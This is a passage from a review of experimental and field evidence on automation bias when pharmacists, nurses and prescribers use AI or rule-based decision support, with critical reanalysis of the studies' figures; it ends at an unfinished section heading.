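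Pharmacists with the histogram had higher trust at the end of the block (P = .04), but the difference was significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test on the same data would give a P value of about .07. Average trust over the whole block was 77 out of 100 with the histogram and 70 without, which was not a significant difference.

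The histogram also lowered trust when the AI correctly advised rejecting a wrong tablet. Trust fell in the uncertainty-aware group but rose slightly in the black-box group. In 16 of the 22 checks of this kind, the histogram showed a wide spread of colours. The pharmacists seem to have taken the spread as a weakness in the tool, though the advice was right and the spread showed the AI's uncertainty. Despite this fall in trust, the uncertainty-aware group made its most accurate decisions in this situation, with 96.1% correct.

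The pharmacists' comments suggest how that could happen. One described slowing down as soon as the plot turned red and yellow, and thought that knowing about the uncertainty was enough. Another thought the plot would be too much for people who were not comfortable with statistics. A third was sceptical at first but came to trust it after seeing more examples.

### The second Michigan experiment

The group ran another experiment, with 50 pharmacists, between April and December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*. According to the University of Michigan's register entry, *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice With Interpretable Machine Intelligence*, the study excluded anyone who had taken part in the earlier waves, so the sample is separate. The entry lists 68 participants, 18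 more than the paper.

Each pharmacist did 100 checks without AI, 100 with the AI's advice next to the pictures, and 100 in which the advice appeared only if it conflicted with the decision they had just made, along with a message asking them to confirm or change that decision. The paper reports trust but not accuracy. On a scale of 0 to 100, trust rose by about 3 points after a correct recommendation and fell by about 16 after a wrong one. These changes became smaller as pharmacists gained experience with the tool.

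The paper's main finding on timing concerns correct tablets that the AI rejected. Trust fell by 18.1 points on a 100-point scale when the AI challenged a pharmacist who had accepted the tablet, and by 16.0 when the advice was visible from the start. This difference is small, and the rating counts don't match the stated design. By that design, each block had 16 correct tablets that the AI rejected, so 50 pharmacists should have produced about 800 ratings, but the paper lists 76 when the advice was visible from the start. For wrong tablets that the AI accepted, it lists 800 where the design implies 250. The two labels may have been swapped. If so, the finding is about wrong tablets that the AI accepted, and the advice on when to interrupt pharmacists would need rethinking.

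The same counts roughly show what pharmacists decided in the disagreement-only block before they saw any advice. They accepted 95 (9%) of the 1,045 tablets that the AI had correctly identified as wrong and, if the labels were swapped, 22 (24%) of the 90 wrong tablets that it had missed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that pharmacists tend to miss the same wrong tablets as the model. This is plausible, since 93% of the model's mistakes involved tablets of the same colour and shape. A system that gives advice only when it disagrees with the pharmacist cannot help when both make the same mistake.

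On the same reading, the pharmacists wrongly rejected 3.6% (29 of 798) of the correct tablets that the AI would also have rejected, and 3.5% of the other correct tablets. The photographs that led the AI to a false rejection were apparently no harder for people to judge. If the same is true of the 2023 photographs, the extra rejections in that experiment came from the AI's advice rather than from harder photographs.

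### A random adviser in Tanzanian drug shops

Salim, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding how the use of AI decision support tools affect critical thinking*, tested eight dispensers from Accredited Drug Dispensing Outlets, private shops that provide basic medicines in parts of Tanzania where people have few other places to get them. Many patients go to these shops first. The dispensers have much less training than pharmacists, and the task was diagnosis, so the results apply only loosely to medication checks.

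Each dispenser read ten short case descriptions on a tablet and chose one of four possible conditions for each. The application then picked at random from the three answers the dispenser had not chosen and presented it as the AI's choice, without giving reasons. The dispenser could keep the original answer, switch to the application's or choose another. Afterwards the interviewer, a doctor, announced a "correct" answer designed to make the application seem right.

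In 20 of the 80 cases (25%), the dispenser switched to the program's answer. In another five, the dispenser changed to a different answer. One dispenser never switched to the program's answer, two switched once, two switched twice, and the others switched three, four and seven times. The person who switched seven times made over a third of the switches, and without that person the rate would be 19%.

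The dispensers' first answers were correct in 31.25% of cases, and the random program's in 27.5%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the dispensers knew little about these cases and had little accuracy to lose by switching. Salim and colleagues also noticed more changes on conditions that dispensers rarely see, such as alcoholic ketoacidosis. Taking another opinion on an unfamiliar disease is reasonable. The paper does not report how many of the 20 switches turned a right answer into a wrong one, so we can't tell how much harm following the advice did.

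The dispensers nevertheless rated the program highly, giving it an average of 4.5 out of 5 for reliability and 4.75 for helpfulness, understandably so after a doctor had repeatedly backed it. This endorsement did not make them follow it more, although Salim and colleagues had expected reliance to grow. The paper's case-by-case record shows ten switches in the first five cases and ten in the last five. Salim and colleagues suggest that the dispensers may have been thinking for themselves, known the later conditions better or wanted to prove themselves to the interviewer.

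The experiment had no comparison group that received the same suggestions from a colleague, or that had a chance to reconsider without any suggestion. Some of the 20 switches may therefore reflect uncertainty about the case rather than particular deference to a computer. The dispensers had also worked with the research team for a year on other AI tools, and two of the organisations behind the study were developing such tools for drug shops.

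### Reviewing prescriptions with a language model

Reviewing a prescription takes far longer than comparing two pictures, and advice about it is harder to check.

*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Singapore. The researchers wrote 40 fictional hospital cases containing 91 prescribing errors, which they adapted from real reports. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with a language model's assessment attached. They had 90 minutes for each set of seven or eight cases and never saw the same case twice. A panel of experienced pharmacists and doctors decided which problems each case contained. A correct answer had to identify the problem and the drug, recommend an acceptable action and pose no significant risk to the patient.

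The pharmacists found 46% of the problems on their own and 61% with the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found 51% on its own. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), but the paper's abstract describes the combination as the best performer without mentioning this. Because there were six pharmacists and their scores varied widely, the experiment could have missed a real benefit, and the apparent benefit could equally be due to chance. The researchers also chose this model because it did best on the same cases, which probably makes its score slightly too high. An earlier preprint from the project, *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2024), used 61 errors in 23 cases with older models and junior pharmacists, and does not count as a second confirmation.

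Pharmacists working with the model found 61% of the problems. They would have found about 74% if their mistakes had been independent of the model's and they had kept every problem they found themselves and adopted every correct suggestion. Perhaps the pharmacists and the model both struggled with the same difficult problems. The pharmacists may also have rejected correct suggestions or searched less once they had the model's list. The published results don't show which of these explanations account for the gap.

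The pharmacists did filter the model's output to some extent. The panel recognised only about 35% of the problems the model raised, but 57% of the problems pharmacists raised when using it were correct, slightly more than the 52% when they worked alone.

Dosing was the exception. Accuracy in identifying wrong doses, frequencies and durations fell from 52% without the model to 43% with it, though these were among the most common errors in the cases. Ong and colleagues note that dosing varies between regions and hospitals, and that the model was trained on general data rather than current local guidelines. They also cite research in which wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate. The paper reports dosing accuracy as a single figure, without separating commission errors from omissions.

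The results were more encouraging for the 29 errors that could cause serious harm. The model alone found 52% of them, and the pharmacists found 66% with its help, about one and a half times their unaided rate.

A Shanghai hospital reported much larger gains in September 2026. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested two junior pharmacists, with one or two years' experience, on 213 real outpatient prescriptions from late 2025. Both pharmacists reviewed every prescription. For half of the prescriptions, one worked alone and the other saw the AI's alerts, and they swapped roles for the other half. The model, Qwen3-14B, ran on the hospital's own server. For each drug, the software looked up the official package insert and added the relevant sections to the model's instructions.

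Senior pharmacists judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate. The junior pharmacists found 34 of these when working alone and 61 with the model, so their miss rate fell from 45% to 2%. They wrongly objected to nine of the 151 appropriate prescriptions when working alone and five with the model. Average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12, not counting the time the model took to prepare its output beforehand.

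On its own, the model had flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 appropriate ones. The pharmacists therefore kept nearly all the correct flags and dismissed at least ten of the 15 false ones, which is some direct evidence of appropriate reliance. Each alert included the passage from the package insert that supported it. This presumably made checking easier, but the researchers did not test the alerts without those passages.

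The model missed nothing in this sample, so the study has no information on what happens when it does miss something. A pharmacist who had stopped looking for further problems would have scored as well as one who kept searching. The halved review time could mean that the software did tedious work for the pharmacists, or that they were no longer searching independently. Researchers would need to test a less sensitive model to tell the difference.

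The mix of errors also favoured the software. Of the 67 errors in the 62 prescriptions, 51 were drugs whose indication did not match the recorded diagnosis, which a program can often detect by comparing the diagnosis with the package insert. The sample had no clinically significant drug interactions or confirmed contraindications. Senior pharmacists found that the model made false statements about 10 of the 213 prescriptions even when it had the package inserts, and about 42 when it did not.

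The study used a respectable number of prescriptions (213) but only two pharmacists. The P values (below .001) show that the improvement is unlikely to be an accident of which prescriptions the researchers sampled, but not that other pharmacists would improve as much, particularly experienced ones who miss fewer than 45% of problems to begin with. Liu and colleagues also incorrectly cite the Singapore study as finding a significant benefit when physicians worked with a language model. Its reviewers were pharmacists, and the benefit was not significant.

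### From mock checks to a working pharmacy

These experiments contained far more errors than most pharmacists see. In the 2023 Michigan trial, 24% of vials held the wrong tablet, whereas Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5% in US community pharmacies. The share of the model's recommendations to reject that were correct was still fairly realistic. It was 58% in the experiment, and it would be about half if 1.5% of vials were wrong and the model gave wrong advice at its normal error rate of 1.54%, for right and wrong tablets alike.

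Its approvals were much less realistic, because the AI approved a wrong tablet once in every 50 checks. Under the same assumptions, this would happen about once in 4,300 checks in practice, or once every three and a half weeks at a pharmacy that dispenses 1,215 prescriptions a week, the US average that Lester and colleagues give. The real rate should be even lower, because the model would have to mistake the wrong tablet for exactly the one prescribed. No one has tested whether pharmacists inspect tablets as carefully after thousands of correct approvals as they did during 100 checks with frequent mistakes. If long runs of good advice make people less watchful, the Michigan results underestimate how often pharmacists would miss the AI's errors.

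Unlike pharmacists at work, the Michigan pharmacists learned after each assisted check whether they had been right, so they could keep adjusting their view of the AI. A pharmacist who accepts a wrong tablet at work may hear about it days later from a patient, or never. Rating the AI after every check also prompts people to consider whether to trust it, which nobody asks them to do during a busy shift.

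The stakes and workload also differ from those at work, and it is hard to predict in which direction this shifts the results. The Michigan pharmacists received a fixed payment for completing a quiet session of about an hour with one task, and no patient could come to harm. At work they might check more carefully because a patient's safety and their licence depend on it, but they would also have less time to check because they would be answering the telephone, looking for drug interactions and counting tablets.

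None of the experiments was designed to compare commission and omission errors. The 2023 Michigan results come closest because they separate wrong advice to reject from wrong advice to accept. Accepting a wrong tablet still fits both definitions, however. The system failed to flag a problem, which suggests an omission error, but it also displayed four green ticks in favour of accepting, which suggests a commission error. A cleaner test would compare a false approval with a missing alert.

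## Experiments with nurses and prescribers

Experiments with nurses suggest that wrong AI advice can do more harm than the Michigan pill checks showed. In the largest one, misleading predictions left participants, most of them nursing students, unable to tell patients in danger from stable ones. The most detailed prescribing experiment, from 2017, tested medical students with simple alerts. But unlike any of the pharmacist experiments, it counted omission and commission errors separately.

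### Predicting emergencies in intensive care

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, systems engineers at Ohio State University, published the large nurse experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. They recruited 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

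Every case showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. In one condition, participants saw only this information. In the others, they also saw an AI prediction (the percentage likelihood that the patient would need emergency attention), AI annotations highlighting the relevant data, or both.

The researchers report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that participants performed 53–67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. Ohio State University's announcement of the study, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), gives rounder figures of 50–60% better and over 100% worse.

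The percentages describe how much AI changed participants' ability to separate emergencies from other cases, relative to their unaided performance, so a loss can exceed 100%. Suppose that without AI, their average concern was 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 4.8. A loss of 100% would close it, and a loss of 120% would reverse it, so that participants worried slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

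The algorithm did badly on some cases that the Ohio State participants found easy when they worked alone. A human check should be most useful in such cases, but participants no longer judged them correctly once they had seen a misleading percentage. In the second Michigan experiment, by contrast, pharmacists seemed to miss the same wrong tablets as the model, so they had little chance of correcting it.

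Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo says the solid red bar used to show the prediction overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. If he is right, the annotations might have had more effect alongside a less prominent percentage. Annotations without a prediction also helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, but less strongly.

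Morey and his colleagues object to judging such tools by their average effect. If every prediction were either as good as the best ones in their data or as bad as the worst, a tool that was right nine times in ten would improve performance by about 43% on average. A hospital that looked only at that average would not learn that one patient in ten was getting worse care than without the tool.

The researchers also say the harm did not come from laziness or from participants deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. Their follow-on analyses suggest that participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. This explanation is harder to establish than the effect, because concern ratings do not measure how carefully participants read the chart.

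The sample of 462 people is large for this field, and the lab's earlier projects mostly had 20 to 30. But fewer than 3% of the participants were licensed nurses, and the students took part through a course activity. The study also used only ten cases, so the figures for the most misleading predictions must be based on a few patients, however many people rated them. Because the exercise was remote, participants could not look at the patient in person as a ward nurse can.

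### Wounds, pressure injuries and simulated nurses

A German experiment tested more highly qualified nurses on a simpler task. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024) reported on 133 nurses and 77 doctors who judged from photographs of chronic wounds whether the skin at the edge was macerated, meaning softened by moisture. They judged six images unaided and then six with an AI recommendation beside the image. Three of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers had told participants to expect recommendations, but not that any might be incorrect.

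Nurses agreed with 39.4% of the wrong recommendations and doctors with 37.5%, with each "not sure" counted as half an agreement. It is hard to judge automation bias from these rates without comparing them with performance under other conditions, particularly because the question had only two substantive answers, so guessing would have produced 50% agreement.

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) provides part of that comparison. In this study, 223 doctors and nurses each made six AI-assisted decisions (1,338 in total) on the same wound task. The two papers probably describe largely the same people, so they should count as one experiment. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high when the recommendation was correct as when it was wrong. If participants were right about 61% of the time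 with wrong advice, ten times those odds means they were right about 94% of the time with correct advice. The phrase "ten times more likely" in the abstract therefore cannot be true of the probability of deciding correctly.

Accuracy would then average about 78% across the six images, half of which had correct advice. The 2026 paper found no clear overall change from the unaided images, so participants were probably right about 78% of the time without advice. On this rough reconstruction, a wrong recommendation lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points and a correct one raised it by about 16. The lack of an overall benefit therefore reflects the study's even split between correct and wrong advice more than the usefulness of such software. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, the same rates would give an accuracy of about 91%.

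The 2024 paper concludes that doctors are less susceptible than nurses. The raw difference was only two percentage points, but it grew to nine when the researchers adjusted for factors such as wound-care training and unaided performance. The 2026 analysis, which looked at accuracy across both right and wrong advice, found no significant effect of profession. Together, the papers give little reason to think nurses are more easily misled than doctors.

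At least two experiments have measured separately how nurses respond to right and wrong AI advice. Neither concerns triage or giving medicines. The wider field is also small. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) screened 5,850 articles from across medicine and found 45 relevant studies, with mixed results.

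Other nursing studies measured different outcomes. *Effects of a transformer-based AI-based application to support incontinence-associated dermatitis* describes a pilot at a Munich hospital of an app for assessing pressure injuries and skin damage from incontinence. Researchers observed nurses caring for real wounds and analysed 88 sessions, first 45 without the app and later 43 with it. These conditions were much closer to daily work than photographs on a screen. However, the pilot focused on time, workload and adherence to guidelines, and the two sets of sessions took place months apart without random assignment. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* cites a review of eight intervention studies with 1,173 participants, in which AI decision tools reduced readmissions and transfers to intensive care. These are average effects, and a tool can produce them while still misleading nurses about some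 patients.

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) estimates how accurate an AI system must be for nurses to use it safely. The study shows how scarce data on nurses are, because Tajima based the estimate on experiments in which 3,502 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The simulation calculates errors by multiplying the share of advice that people follow by the share that is wrong. By this calculation, the system must be at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10% when inexperienced nurses do complex tasks.

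That calculation assumes a nurse is equally likely to follow a wrong recommendation and a right one, but participants in the wound experiment accepted about 39% of the wrong recommendations and, by the reconstruction above, over 90% of the correct ones. The main version of the simulation also assumes that a nurse who ignores the advice is always right, which errs in the other direction. Tajima tests variants that relax both assumptions and calls the thresholds illustrative, so they should not serve as a purchasing standard.

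### Prescribing with missing and false alerts

Lyell and colleagues' 2017 study of electronic prescribing is the closest experimental substitute for data on pharmacists reviewing orders. The study predates language models, and its alerts imitated those of rule-based software. It tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree, with an average age of 24. Only seven had previous training in e-prescribing.

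Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated system, working from a short history and a list of three or eight medicines. One medicine on every list was clearly unsafe for that patient. In three scenarios, the software correctly warned about it. In another three, it missed the unsafe medicine and showed a false alert for a safe one. In the remaining three, the students knew they had no alerts. They could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen at any time. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against this reference.

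| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions. When the software missed the problem, students did much worse than they had without any software, even though they could open the same reference just as easily.

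Compared with having no alerts, a false alert changed students' behaviour about twice as much as a missing one. False alerts raised the rate at which they left out a safe medicine (a commission error) by 56.9 percentage points, while missing alerts raised the rate at which they missed an unsafe one (an omission error) by 28.7 points. Omission errors were still more common than commission errors when the alerts were incorrect, because students already missed about half of the unsafe medicines without alerts.

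The experiment does not completely separate the two effects, because every scenario with a missing alert also had a false one. Each patient had exactly one real problem, so a student who dealt with the false alert may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. To measure the harm from a missing alert alone, researchers would have to remove the correct alert without adding a false one.

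Some students evidently had trouble recognising correct alerts as well as false ones. They overrode some correct alerts and prescribed the unsafe medicine, giving reasons such as that it was the patient's usual dose. Some students rejected false alerts for a good reason, that the drug reference listed no such interaction, but others rejected them because the patient regularly took the medicine, which does not show that it was safe.

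Longer cases did not increase automation bias. The simple scenarios contained six pieces of information and the complex ones seventeen, and students made similar numbers of errors in both when the alerts were wrong. Without alerts, they also missed unsafe medicines about equally often in both, so the complex cases may not have been much harder.

Later accounts often get this study's numbers wrong, and the paper's wording makes that easy to do. Incorrect alerts increased omissions by 28.7 percentage points, but the paper says "28.7% more". Its two most quotable figures, 58.8% and 86.6%, are relative changes in the total number of prescribing errors, which fell from 320 without alerts to 132 with correct alerts and rose to 597 with incorrect ones. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* presents them as error rates, so a reader would think that students erred 58.8% of the time when the software was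 right. The totals also include typing slips and other mistakes unrelated to the alerts. The researchers kept 356 scenarios with incorrect alerts in the analysis but only 324 without alerts, so the 86.6% somewhat overstates the increase.

The earlier formula on screening orders assumed that a pharmacist catches 95% of the errors the software flags and 20% of those it does not. The table gives measured values close to these, since Lyell's students caught 91.7% and 22.2%. Without the software, they caught 50.9%. If those rates held, software would have to detect only about 41% of the errors for the students to miss fewer with it than without it. Better reviewers would need better software. Someone who catches 70% unaided would need software that detects about 69%, if they became as careless about unflagged orders as the students did. This calculation counts only missed errors, not the safe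 medicines withheld because of false alerts.

Three years before that study, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt tested general practitioners, who have far more prescribing experience than medical students. The doctors said which drugs they would prescribe for fictional patients, then received advice and could change their answers. Lyell and colleagues report that wrong advice significantly increased changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Harder scenarios lowered the doctors' unaided accuracy but had no effect on these commission errors. The doctors had already given the right answer, so ignorance cannot explain the changes, though it could explain some of the students' mistakes.

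### The effect of experience

The Goddard result shows that qualified prescribers also follow wrong advice. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, is more useful for judging whether experience reduces the problem, because it compared readers with different levels of experience. Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct. More experienced readers did considerably better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced were then wrong more often than right.

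*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 study of X-ray interpretation, found a similar pattern. It recorded participants' answers before and after they saw AI feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points among all participants and by 13.0 among students. Incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 among students.

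A hospital could miss this if it tested a tool mainly on cases the tool handles well. Junior and senior staff would perform alike, and the hospital might conclude that juniors can safely use the tool without supervision.

In the wound experiment, participants with certified wound-care training agreed with 29.1% of the wrong recommendations, while those without it agreed with 45.8%. Participants who did better on the six images they judged without AI advice also accepted fewer wrong recommendations. The researchers estimated a difference of about 12 percentage points between someone who judged all six correctly and someone who judged three correctly. Age made no difference. Kücking and colleagues did link longer work experience to better decisions in their 2026 analysis, but that result combines accuracy with right and wrong advice.

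People had chosen whether to take the wound-care course, so the difference may partly reflect who enrols. Still, the simplest explanation is that someone who can see that a wound edge is macerated needs the AI's opinion less. If so, experience protects people to the extent that it helps them reach the right answer independently, and years in a different specialty would add little. For the same reason, general training about AI may not help much. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions a trial in which doctors with such training still followed wrong advice.

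AI Frontiers is more pessimistic, stating that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI mistake. This is compatible with the radiology results, because a group can do better on average while many of its members do badly. The six factors in the 2024 wound analysis, including training and unaided skill, explained only about 24% of the variation in how often people accepted wrong advice, so a manager could not safely identify the vulnerable staff from their CVs.

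### How the designs affect the results

The experiments differ a great deal in how often the advice was wrong. It was wrong in half of the supported cases in both the wound and the e-prescribing experiments, in 12 of 50 mammograms, and in 18 of 100 assisted checks in the 2023 Michigan trial. Errors this frequent may have made participants more cautious. What participants knew beforehand matters too. Those in the wound experiment weren't told that the AI could be wrong, which probably encouraged them to agree with it. Lyell's students were explicitly warned and told to check, but they still left out nearly two-thirds of the safe medicines that the software falsely flagged.

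Whether people answer before or after seeing the advice may matter more. The general practitioners and the X-ray readers gave an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the other participants could see it while deciding. Incorrect feedback lowered the X-ray readers' accuracy by only 4.8 points, far less than in the mammography experiment. Answering first may have protected them, since they had already examined the image and had their own view to defend, but the tasks, participants and software were too different to be sure. A fair test would randomly assign the same people to see the advice before or after they answer.

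The possible harm also varied. A clinical pharmacist judged one of the nine prescribing errors in Lyell's scenarios potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. The Ohio State cases included patients close to an emergency, while the German participants looked for a single complication in a photograph. Participants followed wrong advice even when the consequences in the scenario could have been severe, but as in the Michigan trials, no real patient was at risk.

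### What probably applies to pharmacists

The effect of missing alerts is the most likely to carry over to pharmacists. Lyell's students compared a list of medicines with a patient's history and could look up each drug, which is close to what a pharmacist does when reviewing an order. Pharmacists know far more about medicines than medical students do, so their error rates should be lower. But the Singapore pharmacists, working alone, found only 46% of the problems in their test cases, though the scoring was stricter and the cases may have been harder. If a pharmacist checks less because nothing has flagged an order, errors will get through however skilled that pharmacist is. The effect could be much smaller than 28.7 points, and no one has measured it in pharmacists.

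False alerts probably do less direct damage in a pharmacy than in the experiment, where the students could remove a medicine with a click. A pharmacist who believes a false alert will usually have to contact the prescriber, who may know why the order is right. The mistake then results in a telephone call and a delay. The prescriber is less likely to catch the mistake after seeing the same alert and believing it too.

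The Ohio State findings apply best to software that estimates a patient's risk or ranks orders by it. A pharmacist looking at an order marked "low risk" is in much the same position as a participant looking at a low percentage beside a deteriorating patient's chart. The information needed to disagree with the score is on the screen, but interpreting it takes more effort than reading the score. The findings are less relevant to pill checking, where pharmacists can compare the pictures directly.

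The findings on specialist skill probably apply to pharmacists too. A pharmacist who adjusts doses for kidney disease every day should be better at spotting bad advice about those doses than a colleague covering the ward for one night. The covering pharmacist also has more to gain from the software when it is right. Kücking and colleagues found the same problem with wounds, where those who stood to gain most from the recommendations were also the most likely to accept wrong ones.

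## Evidence from deployed systems, incident reports and surveys

Hospital software records how staff respond to its alerts on ordinary shifts, with real patients and interruptions. These logs are enormous, but they seldom show whether the response was right.

### Alert overrides and alert fatigue

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million medicines prescribed at two Saudi hospitals. Staff overrode 95% of the alerts, often without recording a reason. Inpatient orders produced 323 alerts per 100 medicines. Under these conditions, people tend to develop alert fatigue, paying less attention to all alerts because so many are of little use.

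A high override rate can be reasonable. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers checked 382 medication alerts from a Korean emergency department against the patients' records and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The sample covered 20 medicines chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share of clinically relevant alerts was probably higher among all alerts.

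Overrides are appropriate much less often for some types of alert than for others. Becker's Hospital Review summarises a study led by Karen Nanji at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where doctors overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate. But only 2.2% were appropriate when the software suggested a different medicine because of the patient's kidney function, and 26.4% when it did so because of the patient's age. Pharmacists should therefore not assume that a doctor had a good reason for overriding a kidney alert.

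When pharmacists verify an order, they often see the same alerts the doctor saw, and many hospitals also show them less serious alerts that doctors never see. In the last three months of 2024, 73 pharmacists at nine outpatient pharmacies in one US health system overrode 93,010 alerts. Of these, 36% were for duplicate therapy, 29% for food interactions and only 7% for interactions between drugs. Duplicate therapy alerts were common partly because the software counted expired prescriptions as active, so it could warn about a medicine the patient had stopped taking.

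To override an alert, these pharmacists usually clicked one of four reasons. They chose "Clinician Reviewed", the first button in the row, 89.4% of the time. They chose "Inaccurate Warning" 48 times in three months, even though many of the duplicate alerts were plainly out of date. A manager relying on these reasons would conclude that the alerts were almost never wrong. Pharmacists typed an explanation for only 78 of the 6,923 overrides of severe or contraindicated drug interactions. They may have checked the others carefully, but the log doesn't show whether they did. It also contains only overrides, so the override rate can't be calculated from it, and nobody assessed whether the decisions were appropriate.

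Judging overrides by their written reasons has a similar weakness. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* used this method for the most severe alerts that doctors and pharmacists overrode at a hospital in Jeddah. A pharmacist who phones the doctor, resolves the issue and types "ok" could score worse than one who types a plausible reason without checking anything.

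Vendors offer to solve alert fatigue by showing fewer alerts. FDB (2026), which sells drug databases and alerting software, says its product cut alerts at a large US community pharmacy chain from 241.5 to fewer than 50 per 250 prescriptions, and that pharmacists accepted more than 75% of its recommended actions. FDB calls this a 70% reduction in alerts, but its figures imply at least 79%. The announcement has no figures on how many of the removed alerts mattered or how many of the accepted recommendations were right.

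The product reduces alerts partly by suppressing repeats of those a pharmacist has already overridden. This makes sense if the pharmacist considered the first alert properly, but the software will also hide later warnings if the pharmacist dismissed the first one without thinking.

### Machine-learning flags at Sainte-Justine

The best field evidence on how pharmacists respond to machine-learning flags comes from CHU Sainte-Justine, a mother-and-child hospital in Montreal. Hogue, Chen and colleagues tested a model there that flags unusual medication orders. They reported the study in 2020 as *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions* and published the final version in 2021 as *Pharmacists' perceptions of a machine learning model*.

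The model was trained on ten years of the hospital's orders. It compresses a patient's medication list into a short numerical code and then reconstructs the list from it. Common combinations are easy to reconstruct, so a drug that the model fails to reproduce is probably unusual for that list. The model's input includes each drug and its dosage form but not the dose, route or frequency, so it could not detect a tenfold overdose of an otherwise ordinary medicine.

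Between April and August 2020, 25 pharmacists rated 12,471 orders for newly admitted patients as typical or atypical before seeing the model's predictions. They rated 631 orders atypical. The model flagged 166 of these (26% sensitivity) and missed the other 465. It also flagged 304 orders that the pharmacists considered typical. Of the orders it did not flag, 3.9% were atypical, compared with 5.1% of all orders, so the absence of a flag was only weak evidence that an order was typical.

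The model did better on whole medication lists, which the researchers called profiles. They counted a profile as atypical if the pharmacist had rated at least one order in it as atypical. After rating the orders, the pharmacists saw the model's classification of the profile and said whether they agreed.

| Model's verdict | Profiles | Atypical by the pharmacist's first ratings | Atypical by the pharmacist's response to the verdict |
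|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | 396 | 195 (49%) | 263 (66%) |
| Typical | 960 | 66 (7%) | 38 (4%) |

On balance, the pharmacists came to accept the model's flag on 68 of the 201 profiles they had first considered typical, and the absence of a flag on 28 of the 66 they had first considered atypical. The second shift is more worrying because the pharmacists had already found something unusual and then agreed with a model that had not flagged it.

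Hogue and colleagues take the higher figures as a sign that pharmacists agreed well with the predictions, but no independent panel judged the profiles, so the figures do not show who was right. The question had also changed, so a pharmacist who had marked one order as atypical could agree that the whole profile was typical without changing their mind about that order. Some of the shift towards the model's flags may also have been useful, if the flags drew attention to something the pharmacist had overlooked.

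Atypical orders are also not always wrong. A rare disease may require a rare combination of drugs, while the model can classify a bad habit as typical if a whole department shares it. Some pharmacists said they might have rated orders by clinical appropriateness rather than typicality, which would have lowered the model's measured performance. Hogue and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use the model alone and suggest combining it with rules.

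In everyday use, hospitals are likely to measure how often recommendations are accepted. *Pharmacist-led surgical medicines prescription optimization and prediction service improves patient outcomes* reports that after one hospital introduced a machine-learning model, colleagues' acceptance of pharmacists' recommendations rose from 43.9% to 71.3%. These figures don't show how often the pharmacists followed the model or whether they were right to do so.

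### Prescriptions that nobody reviews

A Paris hospital has audited the prescriptions its decision support system did not flag. *A machine learning–based clinical decision support system* (Corny, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the software, which combines machine learning with rules to estimate the probability that a patient's current orders need a pharmacist's review. Pharmacists concentrate on the patients with high scores. During the audit period, the tool classified 55% of the hospital's prescriptions as not needing review.

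In *Assessment of a hybrid decision support system using machine learning*, Levivien, Cavagna, Grah and colleagues (2022) compared low-scored with high-scored prescriptions in a randomised, single-blind study to test whether the low-scored ones were free of serious problems. Problems were significantly less common among the low-scored prescriptions. The hybrid system detected 94% of the severe problems, compared with 20% for a conventional decision-support system.

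Even at 94%, the tool misses some severe problems, and pharmacists won't find these if they don't review low-scored prescriptions. But Levivien and colleagues note that pharmacists in most French hospitals don't review every prescription anyway. Where pharmacists would otherwise choose which prescriptions to review by ward or habit, the tool could easily save more patients than it harms. In a hospital where a pharmacist reviews every order, it would remove a check that patients now have. The audit tested the software and not its users, so it doesn't show how carefully pharmacists read the unflagged prescriptions they do review.

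### The Singapore platform

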